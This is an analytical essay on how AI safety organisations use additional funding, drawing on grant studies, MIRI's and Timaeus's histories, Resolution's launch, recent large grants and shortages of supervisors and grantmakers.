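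A young organisation's growing budget is poor evidence that its research is improving or that its returns to funding are increasing. If a second funder gives money because the first one did, and a third because the first two did, only the first may have judged the organisation independently.

### Do narrow losers do better?

An American study seems to suggest that missing a grant can even help junior scientists. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 who narrowly won a large NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. In those years, 16.1% of the papers by those who missed were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person.

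These figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and a narrow loss raised the chance of leaving it permanently by about 12.6 percentage points. If the losers who left were the weaker ones, those who remained would look better even if failure had not improved their work. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until equal shares of both groups remained, and the losers still did better.

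That adjustment may be too small. Suppose that 40 of 100 winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a partner's job, while 50 of 100 losers leave because their recent papers have attracted little interest. Removing the ten weakest of the remaining winners makes the groups the same size, but many of the winners left still have weak papers and none of the losers do. The remaining losers' advantage could then be entirely due to who stayed, so funders should not expect to improve anybody's work by turning them down.

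The study is also limited as evidence about going without money. Many narrow losers must have won other grants soon afterwards, because their NIH funding over the first five years averaged only $270,000 less than the winners', with no significant difference after that. A new nonprofit faces a much more severe setback if its only large funder turns it down.

### Longer grants that tolerate failure

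The terms of a grant can matter as well as its size. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, with similar scientists who relied mainly on the NIH. The institute typically appointed people for five years, let them change direction freely and was lenient at the first review. It gave those it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for other support. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and were hard to renew without results.

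The comparison covered 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 controls who had won early-career prizes. There was no cut-off to use, so the study gave more weight to controls with similar funding and publications, and looked at how each person's output changed. The appointments increased the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The institute's scientists also moved into newer topics. They published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which suggests they took more risks.

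The benefits appeared only after four or five years. The two groups had about the same output for the first three years, so a funder who compared them at that point would have concluded that the more generous terms made no difference.

The institute's scientists also had more money, and according to Azoulay and colleagues, they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The results therefore do not show that patient funding raises returns, though papers per dollar would not capture the value of a few exceptional discoveries. The institute may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do original work. The blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true and questions whether the model would work outside a small elite.

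A programme that did have a cut-off provides some support. The US Air Force traditionally asked small firms for solutions to narrow problems, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. After 2018, it also let them propose anything they thought it would need. According to NBER, winning an open competition increased patenting, venture capital and the chance that the military would use the technology, while winning a traditional one had no measurable effect on any of these. The open competitions attracted different firms, but their effects were also larger among firms that entered both kinds. An AI safety funder may likewise gain more from loosening the terms of a grant than from enlarging it.

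### From firms and scientists to research nonprofits

These studies cover companies and individual scientists, and some of their findings apply better than others to a new research institute. Howell's finding that first awards have a strong effect probably carries over best, because a new nonprofit also struggles to prove itself before it has any money. But at the invented organisation's assumed $250,000 a year per researcher, a $150,000 award would pay for only about seven months of one person's work. That could fund a first result that persuades other funders, but it would leave a group far below most estimates of critical mass.

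The weak effect of the $1 million award applies less well to AI safety organisations. Successful energy firms could leave the programme for venture capital, whereas successful AI safety nonprofits usually still depend on philanthropy and will keep applying to the same few funders. Most of the best organisations should therefore be among those applying for a second grant. Howell's result is a reason to check what a second grant would add, but it is weak evidence that it would add very little.

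Later funding is also less informative about a nonprofit than about a firm. An investor in an energy company expects to lose money if the technology fails. A donor who funds an AI safety organisation after another donor has done so has no such financial stake in its success, and may be relying on the same conversations and references. The Dutch results are therefore a better guide than the American venture capital figures to what a nonprofit's fundraising success means.

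All the cut-off studies also concern applicants whom the funder nearly rejected, whereas a funder thinking of expanding its best grantee from eight researchers to twenty wants to know about an organisation at the top of the ranking. This difference may not matter much in Howell's data, where the rankings did not predict success, but in the Dutch competition the higher-ranked applicants had better research records both before and after. AI safety funders could record the applicants they narrowly reject and follow them in the same way, but it would take a long time to learn much, since Howell's comparison drew on 428 competitions.

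## What do the histories of AI safety organisations show?

Few AI safety organisations have grown large, so much of the evidence about their growth comes from individual histories rather than comparisons of thousands of firms like Howell's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published budgets, hiring plans and judgements of its own research for more than a decade. Its research team grew from three people to twenty before its leaders gave up on the programme behind most of that growth. Timaeus went from a six-month project to part of Resolution in three years. Manifund describes this as a 53-fold return for Timaeus's first funders. Resolution is now trying to grow faster than either MIRI or Timaeus did.

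### What MIRI planned to do with more money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI (2024), the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe. In 2013 it began to focus on Agent Foundations, a mathematical research programme on how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, judge claims it cannot prove and trust its own reasoning.

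By mid-2015, MIRI had three researchers and two more about to start. In the previous year, the three had published five papers and written about ten technical reports. Soares (2015), MIRI's executive director, told donors what the organisation would do at each of five levels of funding.

| Amount raised | What MIRI would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Hire one to three more researchers and keep a year's reserves |
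| $500,000 | Grow to ten core researchers within the year and start some side projects |
| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians worldwide, offer better pay and grow as fast as it sustainably could |
| $3 million | Improve equipment and operations, run conferences and programming contests, and build longer reserves |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

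Soares's list seems to describe two successive returns functions. The second $250,000 would pay for two to four more researchers, while much of the money between $500,000 and $3 million would go on recruitment, pay and support. At $6 million, MIRI would start a new team, and the returns to that team could rise and fall separately. Returns to an organisation may therefore diminish and then recover when it can afford a new line of work. However, the list is a fundraising document, and Soares did not estimate how much research each funding level would produce.

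The campaign raised $631,957, enough for the second target. MIRI's *2015 in Review* (2016) reports that four researchers joined that year, but the research team grew only from three to six because Soares had moved into management. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) says the organisation was still aiming for a team of about ten. MIRI judged that its research had gone as expected in most areas, better than expected on reasoning about unproved mathematical claims, and worse on designing AI systems that tolerate their designers' errors.

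### A funder's attempt to measure the marginal return

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether one more researcher would make a valuable contribution, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff. MIRI's whole record would have been better evidence of its average return than of its marginal return.

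Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the research, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand it. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also thought the research especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the larger grant.

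MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which lent some support to this view. The main reason for the grant was one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy had already considered an unpublished version of this result in 2016.

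Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' arguments, but it increased the grant because the new review made it more plausible that MIRI's work had a small chance of being extremely valuable. If one expert's opinion could move Open Philanthropy from $500,000 to $3.75 million, its estimate of the marginal return must have been very uncertain, even after an unusually thorough review.

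### Growth from 2017 to 2020

MIRI (2017) announced a plan to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, to work on new approaches alongside Agent Foundations. It had previously meant to stop growing at 13 to 17 research staff, but no longer expected to run out of high-priority work. It said its ability to use more money was roughly linear in the number of researchers it added, which amounts to a claim of constant returns to staff. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) adds that the new approaches benefited much more from a larger team, which suggests increasing returns.

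| Year | Spending MIRI forecast in 2017 | Actual spending | Research staff at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | $2.1 million | About 11 |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million | About 14 |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | About $6 million | About 19 |

MIRI (2019) reports eight additional research staff since the end of 2017 and a ninth who would bring the team to 20 in February 2020. MIRI therefore nearly met its hiring target, but it spent about 70% more in 2019 than it had forecast.

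Part of the reason was that donors gave more than MIRI had expected, and MIRI (2018) reports finding more ways to use the money. In 2018 it spent about $170,000 on nine interns and about $300,000 on securing, renovating and fitting out a larger office. It also ran eight workshops to introduce programmers to AI safety and raised the pay of some staff who had been earning well below market rates. One of that year's workshop attendees joined MIRI full time, and several joined other safety organisations.

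In 2017 MIRI spent about $190,000 per member of its research staff. Between 2017 and 2019, its annual spending rose by $3.9 million while the research staff grew by eight, an increase of about $490,000 per additional researcher. A funder who relied on the 2017 average would have expected eight more researchers to cost about $1.5 million a year. If each researcher added the same amount of research, MIRI had constant returns to staff but diminishing returns to money.

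The $490,000 figure overstates the cost of employing one more person. Some of the additional money raised the pay of existing staff who might otherwise have left, and the workshops also benefited other organisations. But these costs were part of how MIRI grew. In Kenna and Berche's model, an extra researcher needs only a post, whereas MIRI also had to find candidates, train them and give them somewhere to work.

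### A programme that "largely failed"

It was hard for anyone outside MIRI to tell how well the new research was going. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains its policy of keeping results private by default. Scott Garrabrant, who led Agent Foundations, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas of its public research. Progress matched the prediction in two areas and fell short in three. More of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so these scores are weak evidence about MIRI's research as a whole.

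At the end of 2019, Soares said that progress had been slower than expected and that he had hoped for exciting results sooner, though he still expected them reasonably soon. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) reports a grant of $7.7 million in April 2020, its largest to MIRI up to that point and more than the earlier grants of $500,000, $3.75 million and, in 2019, $2.65 million combined. Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and a committee's combined judgements determined the amount.

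Eight months later, MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it was changing its strategy. Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

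What the failure implies about returns depends on its cause. If the theory was wrong, more researchers would have added very little, whether MIRI had ten or a hundred. If the subject was very hard, a larger team might have succeeded eventually. If the problem was execution, better management or more experienced engineers might have helped more than a larger team. In any case, MIRI had grown well beyond twelve researchers, the upper critical mass that Kenna and Berche estimated for applied mathematics, without the success it hoped for.

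Working closely together may have helped MIRI to abandon its 2017 programme sooner. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked in groups in rural areas. They reported faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was leaving that programme. If that is right, bringing researchers together helps them give up on bad ideas earlier, a benefit that would not show up in counts of papers.

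Open Philanthropy's reviewers assessed Agent Foundations in 2016, and the programme that failed was a later one, so the failure does not prove that they were right. MIRI also supported *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on how a trained AI system might acquire goals different from those its designers intended. MIRI considered it about as important an explanation of the problems as its own overview of Agent Foundations. It had five authors, of whom one was on MIRI's staff, one was an intern and three were outside collaborators. MIRI later hired the intern, Evan Hubinger. This example is better evidence for spending on internships and collaboration than for spending on a large permanent team.

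### From research to public persuasion

After 2020, MIRI scaled back its technical research and some researchers left. MIRI (2024) reports that annual spending between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive to their warnings than they expected. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term.

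MIRI (2025) put its spending that year at about $7.1 million, close to the 2020 level. But it had about seven people working on communications and a separate governance team, and its most prominent product was a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A graph of MIRI's output against its budget would therefore mix two kinds of organisation and would not show the returns to funding for either.

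MIRI stayed funded after its research failed. Donations from 2020 and 2021 helped it go six years without a fundraiser, so money given largely for technical research also paid for the search for a new strategy. When it appealed for $6 million at the end of 2025, it raised $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together with the money from the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Some donors may have been supporting the new strategy and others the people behind it, rather than rewarding the earlier research.

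### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Timaeus started much smaller. Its founders proposed on Manifund to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They promised papers and, by the end, a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. In August 2023 they received $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, who are given budgets by Manifund to distribute as they see fit. Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000.

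Timaeus' founders said in a later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that their first research had validated the approach, and they asked for money to extend their funding from six months to about a year. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution.

Manifund (2026) estimates that if Timaeus had been a company, its first donors would have made about 53 times their money. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the first $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on its whole regranting programme.

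The calculation assumes Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. If a company sells 20% for $600,000 one year and 20% for $32 million a few years later, its value has risen 53-fold. But growing companies usually raise money by creating new shares, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. If each year's new investors receive 20% of the company, the original investors keep about half of their stake after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The table shows how the return changes with this and other assumptions.

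| Assumption | Return on money given in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 times |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit for Resolution's grant | 133 times |
| Only the unconditional $108 million counts | 36 times |
| New investors receive 20% of the company each year | 27 times |
| Both of the last two changes | 18 times |

If the multiple were 27, the first $143,000 would be worth $3.9 million, which would not cover the cost of the regranting programme. Manifund gave Timaeus 20% of the credit for Resolution, a share it considered conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But much of the credit may belong to Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) who did not come from Timaeus.

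A more serious problem is that even a correct figure would measure fundraising. Resolution has not yet done the research that its grant pays for, and nearly all of the supposed gain comes from one funder's decision. Unlike investors in a successful company, Timaeus's donors have no shares to sell, and society gains only if the research turns out well. The Dutch competition that Bol and colleagues studied shows that early grants can lead to much more funding without any visible improvement in research.

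The 53-fold figure also doesn't show whether returns to funding Timaeus were increasing. If its budget and its useful research both grew 53-fold, its average return would be unchanged. To learn more, a funder would have to compare Timaeus's findings from its first $600,000 with those from the $3.5 million it received from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

A better argument for Manifund's grant is that, according to Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, the early money let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. An earlier start is a benefit, especially if advanced AI is only a few years away. But Hoogland's account also suggests that Timaeus might have found other funding, so the grant may account for the earlier start but not for all of the group's later work.

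### The case for one large organisation

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, plans to have a large office in Berkeley, with other staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Even without the conditional part of its grant, it has more than five times what MIRI spent from 2017 to 2020.

The founders wrote in their launch announcement that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to make superintelligent AI safe, so they will try many at once. This is a reason to fund several approaches, but not necessarily to put them in one organisation. If five approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%, whether or not they are in the same organisation. The case for one organisation depends on whether sharing it makes each approach more likely to work.

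Besides their main example of singular learning theory and scalable oversight, the founders describe other fields that might help each other. In debate, a proposed safety method, AI systems argue with each other and a judge decides who is right. Game theory might show that honest argument is the winning strategy, but that result is useless if training never leads the systems to adopt the strategy. Learning theory might show whether training would do so. In another example, work on understanding what AI models know has produced unproved conjectures that specialists in complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) might be able to settle.

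The founders say that working together while at AISI and Timaeus was one of their main reasons for joining forces. That experience is evidence that the fields can benefit from each other. It also shows that people can discover this while working in separate organisations, so the remaining question is how much faster they will make progress in a single organisation.

If closer contact raises each of the five approaches' chance of success from 10% to 13%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 41% to 50%. But a single organisation may also make its projects more alike, because the same leaders choose them and everyone hears the same arguments. If there is a one-in-four chance that a shared mistake ruins all five, the overall chance falls to 38%, which is lower than the 41% from keeping them apart. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has collapsed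 into too few approaches, and worry that the same could happen to them.

Shared security is a more straightforward advantage. If access to the most advanced models requires secure facilities, several small groups would each have to pay for their own, share one or do without the models. The founders add that the AI company may not be the only one deciding who gets access.

The founders also expected a single large organisation to attract donors more easily, and hoped to raise $100–150 million at first and at least ten times as much later if the first research went well. Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant only six weeks after their first conversation. One large grant saves time for a funder with few staff, but it would do so even if five smaller organisations could do the same research for the same money.

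MIRI had considered a similar structure at the end of 2020, after the failed programme. It would have hosted varied approaches to AI safety, with some exchange of ideas between them. MIRI chose public persuasion instead, so its history does not show whether this structure would have worked.

### The costs Resolution admits

When Resolution recruits scarce senior researchers, the loss to the field depends on where they come from. In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving argued that safety researchers at AI companies face diminishing returns because the companies already have many of them. He thought that many would do more good in government or at a nonprofit, and that their former colleagues would take over part of their work.

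If he is right, Resolution will add most to the field by hiring from AI companies. But its first researchers came from a nonprofit and a government institute. Irving described AISI as the largest source of AI safety research capacity in any government, so the departures from it may be a significant loss.

Resolution offers salaries well above those of universities and other nonprofits, though it will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. If smaller groups have to raise salaries to keep people, the field will pay more for the same number of researchers.

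The founders also do not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. They acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, especially if senior people who would have taught them elsewhere move to Resolution. The policy may also miss one of the benefits of gathering strong scientists, because Waldinger found that benefit for PhD students but not for established academics.

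Resolution's main response to the disadvantages of size is a federated structure, in which a handful of largely independent research directors will report to Irving. The areas of research will depend partly on who agrees to join. The structure should preserve some of the variety of separate organisations and reduce the risk of one mistake ruining everything, but it won't increase the number of experienced researchers.

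Resolution plans to help the rest of the field by using a small part of its grant to fund outside research and shared services. It also intends to publish quickly, encourage donors to support smaller organisations and share its tools for automating research where it can. The founders note that tight security might prevent them from sharing those tools. In that case, the security that best justifies a large organisation would also limit how much others benefit from its work.

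After receiving the grant, Resolution said it was growing rapidly and advertised for research scientists, engineers and operations staff. The number of people it hires will be an early test of its ability to recruit. It will take longer to find out whether theorists from different fields solve problems together that they could not have solved separately.

### Expansions at Redwood, Epoch and FAR.AI

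Several established organisations are expanding at the same time. Coefficient Giving reports a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from AI systems that are trying to cause it. It also reports a grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its work on data and benchmarks and starting programmes on the economics of AI. Its grant from Coefficient Giving is more than twice what the funder gave it over the previous four years, so its annual support from the funder is rising by a factor of at least 2.7. That is close to the planned increase in capacity, which suggests Epoch expects its costs to grow roughly in proportion to its size. MIRI made a similar assumption in 2017 and then spent much more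 than it had planned.

FAR.AI's plan to double its research staff is part of a broader expansion. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* also describes a new technical governance team, places for at least 20 fellows a year and an increase from two to three workshops a year. FAR.AI aims to make three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 but does not define a breakthrough, so donors could disagree about whether it has succeeded. MIRI's predictions for 2018 were also imprecise, but the person who made them scored them publicly, including the disappointments.

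### What individual histories can show

People usually study an organisation because something remarkable happened to it, which makes remarkable outcomes look more common than they are. Suppose 100 groups each raised $600,000 in 2023, and three years later one gets credit for $32 million of a larger grant while the other 99 have closed. The successful group's donors appear to have made 53 times their money, but all the donors together gave $60 million for a "return" of $32 million, about half of what they gave. Manifund could make its comparison much more informative by listing every group its regrantors supported in 2023, with each group's later funding and research.

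A single history can still disprove a general claim, though it can't show how often something happens. MIRI's history shows that an organisation can have plenty of money, nearly meet its hiring targets and grow to about twenty researchers without its main programme succeeding, and that even its leaders can take three years to see the failure clearly. Timaeus's history shows that a group can start with a grant of $143,000 and, within three years, persuade a major funder to support it on a much larger scale.

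No one can observe what MIRI would have achieved if it had stayed at eleven researchers. It might have reached the same conclusion for less money, or taken several more years. The slope of its returns function depends on the difference between what it did with the additional money and what it would have done without it, and its published history shows only what it did.

The current expansions are a better opportunity to learn, because the organisations have announced their plans before anyone knows the results. Funders could record now what research they expect from each organisation, what it will cost and what would count as failure. They could also follow similar organisations that stay small, because better AI tools will probably make researchers everywhere more productive. If FAR.AI produces three times as much with twice as many researchers, part of the increase may come from those tools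 rather than from its size.

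## How fast can AI safety organisations put more money to use?

An organisation's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend in a given time without its work getting worse. Money beyond that amount brings steeply diminishing returns in the short run, even if the organisation could use it well two years later. MIRI nearly met its hiring target between 2017 and 2019 but spent far more than it had forecast, which suggests that donations can grow faster than a research team can.

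### How much new money is there?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund (2025) estimated total spending on AI safety at roughly $100–500 million a year.

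Organisations will not spend all of this in 2026, because large grants usually cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $138 million, but they run for two and three years, so they provide about $58 million a year. A tripling of commitments may therefore mean a much smaller increase in this year's spending.

The sale of Anthropic's shares could bring in far more. According to an Associated Press report published by KSL, the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with its own. But many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope to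 receive some of this money.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 2% of the money went to AI safety, the field would receive $800 million a year, not far below Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026, but if only 0.2% did, it would receive $80 million. A funder therefore cannot plan around the projection without some idea of what the new donors care about.

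The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even larger assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that its shares and rights to shares were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away only about $41 million that year, nearly all of it to community organisations.

The OpenAI Foundation has since increased its giving. In *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), it promises at least $1 billion over the following year for medical research, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

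Much of that money is for other purposes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits in local services, the arts and journalism. Even AI resilience is broader than AI safety research. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) says it includes protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics.

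| Money | Stage it has reached | Amount for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: over $1 billion in 2026 | Partly committed, partly expected | All of it, including security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation: several hundred million dollars | Paid | Not announced |
| OpenAI Foundation: $1 billion, including the sum above | Approved | Not announced |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion for health and AI resilience | Pledged | Not announced |
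| Anthropic's founders: $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged | Not announced |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund: 5% of its shares | Planned | Not announced |

### Who can supervise the new researchers?

There is no general shortage of people who want to do AI safety research. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, a large training programme, reports that 80% of its past participants went on to work in AI safety. Zurek doubts that the proportion is much higher at other programmes and thinks it may be lower.

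If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, possibly more than it already employs. A reader of Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, extrapolated from earlier counts to estimate that the field had about 1,400 full-time staff. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low because the counts missed people at AI companies and universities.

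AI safety organisations are short of experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers. In interviews Zurek describes, hiring managers said they had so few senior researchers that they looked for recruits who could contribute without much supervision. Research managers are especially hard to find, even though a good one need not be an outstanding researcher.

A shortage of supervisors can limit how much new money an organisation can use. Suppose an organisation has eight researchers, three of whom can each supervise up to three others. It has room for twelve researchers in all, so it can hire four more, which would cost $1 million a year at $250,000 each. To reach twenty, it needs five supervisors. A donor who gives $3 million a year for twelve new researchers is relying on the organisation to find two more supervisors among them. If it finds none, about $2 million a year will go to researchers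 without a supervisor, or to something other than researchers.

The organisation can also train its own supervisors, but this takes time. If a third of its junior researchers become supervisors after two years, an organisation that starts with three supervisors and nine juniors will then have six supervisors and room for 24 people. At this rate, its maximum size doubles every two years, however much money it has.

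A shortage of operations staff imposes a similar limit. Finance and legal specialists can come from any industry, but Zurek reports that organisations want heads of operations with both long experience and close knowledge of AI safety. Candidates usually have one or the other. Some posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. One unfilled post can delay the hiring of several researchers.

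Some of the shortage may come from organisations expecting candidates to have both fieldbuilding experience and knowledge of AI safety. Zurek argues that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside the AI safety community, but a reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have been doing similar work for decades. Zurek replied that such people are hard to find, which is a different problem from there being none. An organisation that spends six months teaching an experienced outsider about AI safety might grow faster than one that requires both qualifications from the start.

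Zurek gives no figure for how long it takes to fill a post, but growth rates offer indirect evidence. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Zurek guesses that faster growth might lower quality, but neither funder has said so. Both teams were small, and a group of 60 might not be able to grow to 150 in a year.

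The sources reporting these shortages often have a stake in the matter. Zurek, who had spent only four months in the field, warns that most of the review depends on a few people who publish a lot, especially staff at MATS and Coefficient Giving. MATS trains researchers, and Coefficient Giving is recruiting grantmakers. Organisations that are failing to hire also have more reason to write about it than those that are succeeding.

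### Are there too few grantmakers?

An organisation can't spend a grant until somebody decides to make it. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If they distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17–33 million on average. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually not be granted for another year.

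Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so it has simplified how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Only 12 days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Faster decisions let the same staff grant more money but leave less time to find out whether an organisation can use it.

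Readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was as severe as he described. One named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that they said could each absorb another $10 million. If this was obvious to an outsider, it is unclear why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them.

Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons for such gaps. An organisation may want money from other donors so that it does not depend on one. It may have found a use for more money since its last grant, or be waiting for somebody to investigate it. Or its uses for the money may be good but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard.

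The returns to more funding depend on which reason applies. If an organisation is waiting for an investigation, hiring another grantmaker could release money that would achieve a lot. If its remaining projects fall below the funder's standard, it has diminishing returns, which another grantmaker would not change. Muehlhauser did not say how common each case was, so the exchange does not show how much useful funding the shortage of grantmakers holds back.

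Another reader calculated that 1,400 staff and 50 grantmakers would mean only 28 staff per grantmaker, or about three average-sized organisations. That seems a light workload, especially as many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. Muehlhauser's team spends much of its time identifying missing projects and finding people to lead them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

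The reply explains the shortage of grantmakers, but it also means that the shortage depends on the funder's strategy. A funder who mostly enlarges organisations it already knows needs few grantmakers, while one who wants to create dozens of new organisations needs many and must also find founders.

### New organisations or larger ones?

The case for creating new organisations goes back to *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023). Marius Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and acknowledged that this made him biased. He argued that existing organisations could not grow fast enough to employ all the capable people who applied. He guessed there were 2 to 20 times as many such people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one for those who would need up to six months and a good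 mentor.

Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if a new group closed, because its members could take the skills they had gained to another organisation, and many of them would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. He proposed a standard grant of $250,000–500,000 to let five people work together for six months. If one group in five became a lasting organisation, funders would spend $1.25–2.5 million on such grants for each success, which is less than 2% of Resolution's grant.

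He also argued from the size of the problem, comparing the roughly 130,000 people employed on the Manhattan Project with the 100 to 500 he estimated were working full time on AI alignment. He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, and doubted that existing organisations could manage this alone. That rate would have given the field roughly 2,000 to 11,000 people by spring 2026. The reader's estimate of 1,400 is below that range, but is too uncertain to show how far the field fell short.

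The main objections were that the field lacked good research plans and people able to lead them, and that mentors were scarce. Hobbhahn replied that leadership can be learned, and that a new group could begin by repeating or extending other people's work. He also said that many fairly junior researchers would make good mentors, and that more organisations would give them the chance to do so.

Other critics thought a few exceptional researchers would make most of the progress, so employing many more people would add little. Hobbhahn pointed out that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Even if the critics were right, it would not follow that the field had already found all of these researchers when it had a few hundred members.

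Some objections would apply even if there were plenty of leaders. One reader worried that more independent organisations would mean more leaks of dangerous information and more research that accidentally made AI more powerful. On the second danger, Hobbhahn replied that funders should back leaders with a record of caring about safety, and that a group with less than about $50 million could not train a leading model.

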